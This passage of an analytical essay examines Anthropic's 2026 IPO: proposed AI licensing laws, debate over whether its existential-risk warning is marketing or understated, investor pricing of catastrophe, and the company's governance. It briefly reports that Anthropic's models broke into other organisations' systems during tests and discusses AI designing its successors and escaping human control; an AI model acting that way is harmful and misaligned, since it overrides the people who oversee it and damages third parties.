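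These are still mainly disclosure laws. The disclosures go to the public and state officials instead of shareholders, and a company doesn't have to show that the danger matters to its profits. That partly answers the complaint that only investors receive a warning. But neither state requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model. A company that publishes its safety plan and follows it can release the model, even if a state official who read the plan would consider the remaining danger too high.

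### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three substantial proposals that members of Congress had before them in December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in who would test a model and what it would have to pass.

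| Proposal | Who would test the models | How the government could block one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | It could block a model it found dangerous, but there would be no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer could not release an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous |

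Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the FDA's system, because it would keep a model off the market until someone approved it. Under Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a developer could release a model unless the government stepped in. The difference matters most when the evidence about a model's safety is unclear, because the developer would have to wait under the MONITOR Act, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let it release the model and leave the public exposed to the risk.

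The SAFE AI Act responds most directly to the externality argument. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so developers would bear more of the cost of the harm. Lawsuits would still recover only what a company could pay, but the Act would also have evaluators test models before the company used them internally. The regulator could limit how fast a developer's models improve, which might slow the AI-driven research that Anthropic described to investors. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

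Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy, and is still a discussion draft. Anthropic has also proposed a law, which would let the Commerce Department stop a model, with a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Anthropic has therefore both warned investors about catastrophe and asked for a public body to have the power to prevent one, although a company that helps write its own rules may prefer a high threshold.

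### The case against a licensing authority

Regulators may not know enough to judge the models. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, raised this concern about a proposal to have the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examine models before release. The examinations would be only as good as the centre's staff and tools, which would have to keep up with every new model. An agency without adequate staff and tools might approve dangerous models and give the public false confidence, much as Dolley's office did with the Kansas insurance company.

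In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who heads the organisation Fathom, says that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. He proposes a competitive market of independent verifiers, which could attract experts whom the government cannot afford. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, they may favour lenient ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies that depended on fees from banks gave high ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. The Institute notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so direct government testing could be faster and more independent.

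A safety authority's possible ignorance is also a weak reason to prefer investors, since small investors would know even less. A government tester could use an unreleased model, question the researchers and read material that Anthropic withholds from the public, while a small investor would have to rely on the prospectus.

Licensing may also protect established companies. OpenAI or Google can afford a large compliance department, while a new competitor may run out of money waiting for a decision. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that even the voluntary process in the June order could favour incumbents and slow innovation. Congress could exempt small developers, but then one of them could build a dangerous model without a licence.

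Delay harms the public as well. American regulators approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. High building costs and weak demand explain much of that, but critics of nuclear regulation also blame the licensing process. Power companies burned coal in the meantime. If advanced AI could lead to cures for major diseases, people could die because a licensing authority was slow, and nobody would blame it for their deaths.

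The political objection has the most evidence. An administration that controls a company's access to the market can demand favours in return. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that officials would begin with reasonable safety demands and then restrict what models may tell people. Conner imagines an administration giving its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other.

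Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why the fear is reasonable. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. A divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as Nolan reports. If an official in that dispute had also controlled a licence for Fable or Mythos, the official would have had a powerful means of pressuring the company.

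This argument works better against the arrangements of June 2026 than against licensing in general. The government already had the power to take a model off the market, and used it without publishing a safety standard. A law could set the criteria, require written reasons and let a company appeal to a court. Conner wants all restrictions on models to come with disclosure and judicial review, and suggests that Congress might be able to overrule them. Such rules would make abuses easier to see, though they would not stop all of them.

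An American licence would not bind developers abroad. According to Lawfare, the loudest objection to the draft June order was that it would slow American companies in their race with China. If a foreign laboratory released an equally dangerous model, refusing Anthropic a licence would do little for safety. But the government could still reduce the number of dangerous models, and the objection is weaker for systems that are well ahead of foreign rivals. People in Singapore, where Bai and Shi were writing, would still have no say in the American agency's decision.

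If a safety authority is to decide, it should be separate from the SEC. The SEC has no mandate to judge safety, and even if Congress gave it one, its staff of mostly lawyers and accountants would be poorly suited to the work.

### What investors decided

Investors decided whether Anthropic's shares were worth $83 given the risks it had described, and in that sense Bai and Shi were right that the matter was left to them. But investors did not decide whether Anthropic could train or release a more powerful model. Anthropic's managers mostly make those decisions.

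The government left the judgement about the technology to the company but kept the ability to intervene. The Commerce Department showed in June that it could force a model out of use within a day, and California can punish a developer that breaks its own published safety plan. But no authority had to find Anthropic's models safe, by any public standard, before people could use them. Congress could change that by passing the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act, but Anthropic would still have to tell its shareholders about the danger.

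## Is the warning publicity, or does it say too little?

Securities law explains why Anthropic had to mention existential risk, but not its choice of words. Some critics think the company talks about catastrophe because it makes AI look powerful and attracts investors. Others think it told investors much less about the danger than its own people believe.

### Newport's argument

Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that critics had long used the phrase "doom marketing" against Anthropic, for "hyping its own products as so good that they're bad". Bai and Shi attribute the phrase to Cal Newport, a computer science professor at Georgetown University, but his essay, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, used the term "doom trolling". The New York Times published the essay in June 2026, four months before Anthropic's public filing,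 so it is about the company's earlier warnings and not the prospectus.

Newport argues that if AI companies believe their products might wreck the economy or wipe out humanity, the only moral response is to stop work and lobby to make everyone else stop. If they don't believe it, he argues, they must be frightening people for some other reason. They may want to "amplify the perceived power of their technology" before their IPOs, or to recruit engineers from a Silicon Valley culture in which such fears are common. He also cites the investor David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get regulations that would hold back smaller competitors.

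If the warning is meant to help the IPO, it would do so by making Anthropic's future models seem more capable. Investors cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so they look for clues about what it will be able to do. They might reason that if its builders fear it, it must be very capable, and should therefore earn a great deal. The warning would then raise the price they will pay for shares, and do the company little damage because the harm it describes lies in the future.

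Newport's main example is *When A.I. Builds Itself*, a report in which Anthropic warned that AI might be getting closer to designing its own successors and that people could lose control of it. Anthropic favoured slowing development if that were possible, but suggested it would have to keep going while less cautious developers did. Newport asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its trucks might soon burst into flames and that the company could do nothing about it.

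Newport also discusses Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April because it could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic gave it to a few organisations so they could fix the flaws, and in June released a version with added safeguards. Newport could not see why Anthropic had not added them in April, and mentions a "jaded interpretation" that the original alarm was a publicity stunt.

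These examples show Anthropic warning and selling at the same time, but they are not direct evidence of what its executives intended. The Mythos delay also has an innocent explanation, since it gave the organisations two months to make repairs. The hacking ability was real. Anthropic later disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The alarm also hurt Anthropic, because soon after the June release the government used export controls to force Mythos off the market. Newport partly interprets this as officials calling Anthropic's bluff.

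His two options also leave out Anthropic's own position, which is that the danger is real, others will build the technology anyway, and it is better for a careful company to be among the leaders. Newport rejects this as an excuse. He points out that when American biotechnology companies worried about genetic engineering in the 1990s, they lobbied for limits and did not rush to clone humans before China could. He may be right that Anthropic should stop, but its decision to continue is weak evidence that it doesn't believe its warnings, because people often keep doing things they believe are dangerous.

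A reader made a similar point in a comment on *Dear AI Companies*, a post on Newport's website about the essay. The reader wrote that fossil-fuel companies in the 1970s knew their products posed grave risks and kept selling them. Another reader replied that those companies had hidden the danger, whereas AI companies advertise it. Advertising the danger is a fair reason to look for a commercial motive, though it does not establish one.

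Newport had apparently been more charitable a month earlier. StationLM's *Deep Questions with Cal Newport*, a summary of his podcast, traces the talk of doom to academic communities that study existential risk. The summary says this thinking became the founders' worldview, "not necessarily as calculated marketing", and seemed to be bad for business. It also says Wall Street was pressing AI companies to sound more measured. If so, Anthropic had a reason to tone down its warnings before going public.

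### The open letter

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had joined an open letter against the company. In the letter, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, the signers accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and racing to build recursively self-improving AI (AI that designs better AI). About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to Frank's *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* ("Just in time for the stock market debut", 2026).

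The signers disagree deeply about AI. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists Nobel and Turing Award winners alongside Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon, signed the letter. So did the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long been sceptical of such predictions. The signers could not agree on whether Anthropic's warning is too strong or too weak. They object to a company using a reputation for safety to gain money and power, and that objection holds whether or not the danger is real.

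The letter is three sentences long and offers no evidence about motive. Some signers also have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for instance, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

The claim about weaker pledges is easier to check. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a commentary on Substack, traces the changes in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In October 2024 the company replaced some numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones. Within a week SaferAI, an independent group that grades how AI developers manage risk, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9. The commentary notes that each time Anthropic loosened the policy, its valuation had risen. But the valuation rose almost continuously in those years, so any policy change would probably have followed a rise. Anthropic had also reserved the right, in the original policy, to revise its commitments if other developers would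 not match them. The changes are a good reason not to rely on Anthropic's promises, but a weaker reason to think its fears are fake.

### Anthropic's own account

The cover of Anthropic's prospectus states its commitment to safety and describes its public benefit purpose. It also explains that a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the board. Elsewhere, Anthropic argues that it has to build more powerful AI to make AI safer. The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* (2026) calls this the central paradox of the offering, because more powerful AI is also more likely to act in unexpected or dangerous ways.

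Anthropic treats safety and profit as compatible. Its president, Daniela Amodei, argued at a Wired event in December 2025 that the market would reward safe AI. She compared the company's reports on its models' failures to a carmaker publishing its crash tests. The pictures may alarm buyers, but they may be more willing to buy the car if they learn that the maker then improved it. Newport's comparison with Ford is almost the reverse. The crucial difference is whether the company can fix the fault, and Newport complains that Anthropic describes dangers it does not claim to be able to fix.

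Her argument works best for harms that customers would suffer themselves. A bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its records or delete its files. It has much less reason to pay for a slightly lower chance of human extinction, since everyone else would share the benefit without paying.

### The case that the filing plays the danger down

Mowshowitz found too little alarm in the prospectus. He thinks Anthropic treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering faults, and plays down how much it would give up for safety. He attributes this to the company wanting credit for a great mission while also wanting to "sound as much as possible like a normal company".

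The grammar supports him, because Anthropic presents the economic transformation as something it believes will happen but attributes the existential danger to the concerns of unnamed people. In the active voice, Anthropic would have had to name them or say "we".

Anthropic's leaders and researchers have been more direct elsewhere.

| Who | When and where | What they said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Podcast interview, 2023 | A 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation |
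| Dario Amodei | Axios event, September 2025 | A 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" |
| Evan Hubinger | Public post, September 2026 | A chance above 10% that AI kills all humans within the decade |
| Dario Amodei | Interview with Anderson Cooper, September 2026 | The chance of things going wrong is "not all that high" |
| Anthropic | Sentence on existential risk, October 2026 | No estimate |

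These estimates do not all measure the same thing. Nolan describes Amodei's range as the probability that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei's remark in 2023 was broader. It covered a catastrophe for civilisation, which could leave many survivors, and it included harm from people, organisations or countries misusing AI. Hubinger's estimate is narrower, because it covers only the death of everyone within ten years. The State of AI quotes him as writing "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Semafor reported his figure without naming him. Both men gave personal judgements, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate such a probability.

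Amodei's answer to Cooper is the most interesting because he gave it while Anthropic was preparing its IPO. Soares describes the exchange in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). Cooper asked whether Amodei earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to whether Coxon, who had just resigned, was mainly worried about Anthropic, and "not all that high" was the closest Amodei came to an answer. The phrase does not strictly contradict 10%, which would be a low chance of rain, but few people would use it to describe a 10% chance of a plane crash. Lawyers usually tell executives to say little in public during an offering, which may account for some of the change in tone.

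The September draft of the filing also did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research, according to 凤凰网's *一边准备上市，一边警告AI可能危及人类* (2026) ("Preparing to list while warning that AI may endanger humanity"), a Chinese summary of Reuters' reporting. Anthropic had said separately that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July. Investors would learn more about how seriously Anthropic takes the danger from its safety spending than from another paragraph of warnings, because money spent on safety cannot be spent on new products.

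Mowshowitz's criticism can go too far. He reports that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Lim (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears*, reports another passage, in which Anthropic warned that the danger to humanity would grow as AI systems took over AI research and outran people's ability to evaluate them. Anthropic therefore disclosed that its plan for success increases the risk, but readers have to combine these passages to see it.

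In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) criticizes a different omission, that such a long section says little about risks to everyone else. He calls for a second prospectus for the public. Anthropic could not have met this demand just by writing more boldly, because the rules for risk factors cover only harm to the investment.

### Which criticism fits the evidence better

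Anthropic put the warning in the risk factors, made it conditional on poor safeguards, and attributed it to unnamed people. A warning written mainly as an advertisement would probably be vivid, focused on Claude, and placed near the front, next to the claims about curing diseases and transforming the economy. The actual wording fits Mowshowitz's account much better than Newport's.

But a company can get publicity from a warning without wording it vividly. Journalists put the most alarming phrase in headlines, which Anthropic and its lawyers could easily have foreseen because reporters had been covering the company's warnings for years. The dull wording is evidence that Anthropic didn't write the sentence to attract attention, but it doesn't show that the attention was unwelcome.

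The company's record over time also fits Newport's account poorly. In 2016, when Dario Amodei worked at Google and had no company of his own to promote, he co-wrote a well-known paper on how AI systems might cause accidents. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, organised by the Center for AI Safety, which turned against his company three years later. Anthropic was already raising private money when he signed, so the 2023 signature is weaker evidence of sincerity than the 2016 paper. But if the IPO had been the main motive, the warnings should have grown louder as it approached, and they instead became quieter in Amodei's interview and in the prospectus.

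OpenAI's behaviour also fits poorly with the theory that warnings of doom raise share prices. It was preparing for an IPO in June too, yet that month it published a cheerful plan, which Newport praises and compares to ordinary marketing. If frightening investors helped sell shares, an optimistic plan would have been an odd choice at that time.

The warning in the prospectus is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, because the law pushed the company to include it whatever those motives were. Suppose an observer initially sees a 50% chance that a company's fears are insincere. Suppose also that a sincere company would include a warning like this 95% of the time and an insincere one 90% of the time, because both have lawyers who worry about being sued. After reading the warning, the observer should lower the chance of insincerity only to about 49%.

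A voluntary and costly act would be more informative. If a sincere company would hold back a finished product 60% of the time and an insincere one only 20% of the time, seeing a company do so should lower an observer's estimate that it is insincere from 50% to 25%. The numbers are invented, but they show why Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is better evidence than its risk factors. Newport's suspicion applies here too, because an insincere company would hold back a model more often if doing so brought enough publicity, and the act would then prove less.

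### A sincere warning can still help the seller

A warning can be both honest and profitable, because its honesty depends on what its writers believed and its profitability depends on how other people react. Newport's argument depends on the idea that it must be one or the other.

James Ooi, a market strategist at Tiger Brokers, told Lim that the disclosures would do more good than harm over the long term because they showed that management was aware of the risks. Serena Lim, an analyst at Phillip Securities, thought investors might at first demand a higher return for holding AI shares. Neither said that the danger made the technology more attractive. Ooi's reason was that candour makes managers look trustworthy, which works only if readers think the warning is sincere.

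The Beijing News called safety Anthropic's most important brand asset. A company can build its brand on something it believes, but it then has a strong financial reason to keep believing it. *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, by the writer Molly White, quotes a similar commentary, which argues that Anthropic sincerely thinks it is the only company sufficiently concerned about superintelligence, and that this belief "excuses decision after decision". On that view, Anthropic's sincerity should not reassure outsiders, because people who are sure of their good intentions may be less willing to accept limits.

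A company that believes in the danger and profits from saying so may still say less than it believes. Anthropic could please investors by appearing careful, but giving its chief executive's estimate of the chance of catastrophe might have frightened them off. The sentence in the prospectus is about what one would expect from a company that had reasons both to mention the risk and to keep the mention short.

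### How other companies describe the risk

Technology companies have warned investors about AI for years, usually in much milder terms. In its annual report for 2018, Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that AI could raise ethical, technological and legal problems that might hurt its brands. Microsoft told shareholders the same year that its algorithms might be flawed and its data biased. Those reports predate today's models, so they show more about how much the language has changed than about how the companies compare now.

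SpaceX is a closer comparison because it owns xAI and went public in June 2026. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has put the chance that AI annihilates humanity as high as 20%, about the same as Amodei's range. By Reuters' page counts, risk factors took up about 14% of SpaceX's prospectus and 31% of Anthropic's September draft. But SpaceX also had to cover rocket and satellite risks, and page counts don't measure how strongly a company worded its warnings about AI.

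Kenneth Goh of the brokerage UOB Kay Hian told Lim in October that he could not recall a major US prospectus warning that the company's own product could pose existential risks. The nearest example he gave was Uber, which disclosed in 2019 that one of its self-driving cars had killed a pedestrian. If his memory is right, SpaceX gave no such warning four months earlier, even though its chief executive's fears were as well known as Amodei's. That would suggest Anthropic had some choice about what to say. It would not show why Anthropic included the warning, because AI is almost all of Anthropic's business but only one of SpaceX's, so an AI disaster matters more to Anthropic's shareholders.

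OpenAI would be the best comparison, since it sells much the same technology and its chief executive, Sam Altman, also signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI submitted a confidential draft filing in June and had not decided when to go public. A similar warning in its prospectus would suggest that the law and the technology explain most of Anthropic's wording. But lawyers often borrow risk factors from earlier filings, so OpenAI's warning could also be similar because its lawyers borrowed from Anthropic's.

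## Can shareholders judge the risk and act on it?

Disclosure helps investors only if they read it, can work out what it means for the share price, and can respond. Anthropic's warning about existential risk is easy enough to read but much harder to price, and public shareholders have almost no power over how the company handles that risk.

### Who reads risk factors

An ordinary reader would need nearly five hours to read the 69,800 words of Anthropic's risk factors. Investors rarely go to such trouble. In *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors* (2017), Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald counted downloads from the SEC's filing system, excluding automated ones, and found that investors requested the average company's annual report only about 28 times in total on the day it appeared and the day after. Anthropic's prospectus must have had far more readers, but most people who heard about the warning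 probably learned of it from the news.

As Douglas accepted in 1934, small investors have some protection if experts read the filings and trade on what they find. Experts did read Anthropic's filing, and Mowshowitz published his close reading two days after it was made public.

There is evidence that risk factors contain useful information. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014), by John Campbell and four colleagues, examined US annual reports from 2005 to 2008, just after the SEC began to require risk factors in them. It found that companies facing more risk wrote more about it and concentrated on the kinds of risk they faced, and that share prices reflected what the companies disclosed.

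Specific wording seems to help investors judge risk. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu, 2016) measured how often companies named particular people, places, organisations, dates and amounts in their risk factors. Markets reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk factors, and analysts judged those companies' risks better. Anthropic's account of its models breaking into other organisations' systems would do fairly well on this measure, but the sentence on existential risk contains no name, date or number.

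Risk factors may also have become less useful over time. *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* (Beatty, Cheng and Zhang, 2019) found that investors in shares, options and bonds reacted to unexpected risk disclosures before the 2008 financial crisis but much less afterwards. One likely reason is that companies afraid of lawsuits had begun to list risks that hardly mattered.

Investors can overlook important changes even in documents they have good reason to read. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen compared successive reports by American companies from 1995 to 2014. Share prices barely moved when a company changed its wording, but over the following months companies that had made large changes did worse than those that had made few. An investor who bet against the companies with large changes and bought those with few could have earned a risk-adjusted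 return of up to 1.88% a month. The largest gains came from changes to the risk factors.

Anthropic's November amendments about the speed of its research contained this kind of change, and a few writers noticed. Shareholders will be able to compare Anthropic's first annual report, due in early 2027, with the prospectus, and they may learn more from any new wording about safety than from the famous sentence about existential risk.

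General warnings about AI are now so common that investors learn little from them. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Lucas Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 American companies. The share of companies mentioning AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Most of these companies wrote about legal and competitive risks, often in generic terms. Researchers have little evidence on how investors respond to a warning of human extinction, because almost no company has given one.

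### Pricing a disaster the company would survive

Suppose investors value a company at $1.5 trillion without considering the danger of a serious AI incident. They then learn that there is a 5% chance of an incident that would destroy 60% of the company's value through lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Such an incident would cost $900 billion, so the expected loss is 5% of that, or $45 billion. The company is therefore worth 3% less than they thought, and an investor who would have paid $100 for a share should now pay $97.

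This calculation assumes that the incident would happen soon and that investors care only about the average result. Cautious investors would want a larger discount, especially if the incident would also lower the value of their other shares.

The main difficulty is the 5%, because there is no long record of AI disasters from which to estimate it. A 1% probability gives an expected loss of $9 billion, and a 20% probability gives $180 billion. But investors also make rough guesses like this about drug trials and oil spills, and they can buy a competitor's shares if they think one company is unusually careless.

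Shareholders' guesses about the risk can also give managers a reason to improve safety. If the company convinced investors that it had cut the chance of an incident from 5% to 4%, its value would rise by $9 billion. For disasters that shareholders would survive and have to pay for, disclosure can therefore do some of what its supporters expect.

### Pricing human extinction

Extinction differs because no investment pays anything afterwards. Investors value a company by adding up the cash they expect from it in every future year, and they count distant cash for less. If the cash grows at a steady rate for ever, the total comes to:

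value = cash flow / (r + h − g)

Here r is the yearly return investors would require if extinction were impossible, g is the yearly growth rate of the cash flow, and h is the yearly chance of extinction. With a cash flow of 10, a required return of 8% and growth of 4%, the company is worth 250 if extinction is impossible. A 1% chance of extinction each year cuts that to 200. At that rate, the chance that anyone is alive to receive the cash falls to about 90% after ten years and 61% after fifty.

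Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within the decade implies a risk of roughly 1% a year, if the risk is the same every year. The formula also assumes that growth and the required return never change and that the risk affects neither.

The danger applies to every other company too, including those that have nothing to do with AI, so a fall of 20% is a weaker reason not to buy Anthropic's shares than it seems.

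| Kind of company | Value with no danger | Value with a 1% yearly chance of extinction | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash flow never grows | 125 | 111 | 11% |
| Cash flow grows 4% a year | 250 | 200 | 20% |
| Cash flow grows 6% a year | 500 | 333 | 33% |

Fast-growing companies lose more because more of their value lies in the distant future. An investor who took the danger seriously might therefore prefer investments that pay out sooner. But that reasoning applies to any fast-growing company, whether or not it makes AI models, and it doesn't favour a careful AI company over a reckless one. An investor who buys shares in a supermarket instead of Anthropic because of the warning is still in as much danger as before.

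The same arithmetic shows why the share price does little to reward a company for preventing extinction. Suppose Anthropic could reduce the yearly chance from 1% to 0.9% by giving up 3% of its own value, or $45 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Every company with 4% growth would then be worth about 204 instead of 200, a gain of 2%. Investors who owned only Anthropic shares would lose 3% and gain 2%, while those who owned a slice of every company would come out well ahead, because 2% of a world stock market worth more than $100 trillion is over $2 trillion, far more than the $45 billion given up. Investors with very broad holdings therefore have a financial reason to want Anthropic to make the sacrifice, but whether they could make it do so depends on votes.

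The danger and the profits may also be linked. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) presents a model in which investors pay extra for AI shares, partly because AI may displace other people's work while making its owners rich. A risk of extinction offsets some of this premium, since AI is most likely to kill everyone in the futures where it also produces enormous growth. Such a risk could lower the price of AI shares a little compared with other shares, but only alongside the hope of huge profits, which raises it.

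### What interest rates might show

If extinction threatens every investment, the risk may be easier to see in interest rates than in the price of one share. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a 2023 post and later developed it into the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. They considered AI powerful enough either to transform the economy or to end human life.

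Real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if people expect either to become much richer or to face extinction. People who expect to be much richer later want to borrow and spend now. People who think they may soon be dead have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. In the simplest models, a 1% yearly chance of extinction adds about one percentage point to the real rate.

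Chow and colleagues found that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or the markets were badly wrong about it. The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds then rose from about 1.5% in early 2023 to around 2.5% in 2025. A 1% yearly chance of extinction would produce a rise of about that size, but heavier government borrowing and many other things could also explain it.

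Some readers doubted that people would behave this way, because someone who spends their savings expecting the world to end will be poor if it doesn't. It may be sensible to plan for the futures in which money still matters. A weaker form of the argument still holds, because rates would rise even if many people saved only slightly less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a different objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing", which makes the effect of expected wealth on borrowing less certain.

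High interest rates would not prove that investors feared extinction, either. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) describes another way AI could raise them. In its model, AI redirects income from workers to the people who control AI systems, and households that are wealthier when AI arrives control more of it. Households therefore compete to be wealthy by then, which pushes interest rates up substantially even with no danger of extinction.

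### Who controls Anthropic

Shareholders who can't price a risk might still try to reduce it by voting. Anthropic divided its stock into five classes and sold the public only Class A.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% of general votes, shared among all holders | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
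| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that general votes elect three of the seven directors. The founders can choose all three with their single Class F share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. Anthropic warned investors that, as a result, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote, as quoted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

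The founders' control has limits. If a majority of them can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. The share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. Public investors would then have a real say in choosing three directors, but the trust would still choose four.

Investors often accept shares with weak voting rights. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies with this structure have also beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. These returns help explain why so few buyers refuse such shares, but they are not evidence that founders handle dangers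 to other people well.

The public's weak votes would matter less if they could still swing a decision. In 2021 the investment firm Engine No. 1 won three seats on ExxonMobil's board after a campaign about climate change, though it held about 0.02% of the company. It succeeded because the largest fund managers supported some of its candidates. At Anthropic, a single share would outvote the same coalition.

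### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to consider more than profit, and the trust isn't answerable to shareholders. Its trustees are meant to have expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's power was to grow in stages from electing one of five directors to electing three.

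Four of the trust's five trustee seats were filled in October. The chair is Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals, and they choose new trustees themselves. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

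The trust's power is less secure than its four board seats suggest. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that one of those seats was empty in early October. The remaining directors were evenly split between those the trust had chosen and those it had not, and the chief executive could break a tie. Mowshowitz also points out that the founders can overrule the trust if employees side with them. The founders and employees know the models in the most detail, but many of them also own a great deal of stock.

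Even a board with full legal authority may be unable to use it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman was chief executive again four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him left. If Anthropic's trustees ever wanted to stop a profitable but dangerous project, they would need directors willing to withstand the same pressure.

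Some of that pressure could come from suppliers. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four other companies bought $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares alongside the public offering. Five of the seven sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic. Zinner explains that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. These rights may give a supplier with no votes more practical leverage than a pension fund with several million, though Zinner notes that their existence doesn't show that anyone has used them to influence the company.

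### Shareholders who did not choose the shares

Many people will soon own Anthropic shares without having read the prospectus or decided to buy. An index fund buys the shares on a list, such as the Nasdaq-100, instead of choosing them on their merits. Nasdaq announced on 3 December that Anthropic would join that index on 21 December, so funds that follow it will have to buy the shares. New companies once had to wait months to join, but under rules relaxed this year they must wait only 15 trading days, as MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) explains.

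Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) reports that more than $800 billion follows the index. If funds buy $6 billion of Anthropic stock, someone with $10,000 in a Nasdaq-100 fund would hold about $75 of it. Total fund purchases are larger when other indexes are included. An estimate in Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) puts index funds' purchases at more than $19 billion in the first month, and another puts them at 29% of the shares sold in the offering.

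Index funds buy the shares regardless of the warning. A fund manager who found the risk factors alarming would still have to hold the shares as long as Anthropic stayed in the index. A saver can leave the fund, but only by selling every other company in it too. Yet index funds, because their holdings are broad, would benefit most if Anthropic accepted lower profits to make extinction less likely. Their managers could press for that in private meetings, where persuasion matters more than votes.

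### What public shareholders can still do

Selling is the simplest response, but it takes no money away from Anthropic. Zinner puts the company's proceeds from the offering and the private sale at about $117 billion after costs, and later trades between investors don't change that sum. A low share price would hurt Anthropic more if it needed to raise money again. It might, since by Zinner's account its contracts require it to pay roughly $71 billion between October 2026 and September 2027. Investors who want to set conditions on safety will have their best opportunity when the company next raises money from them.

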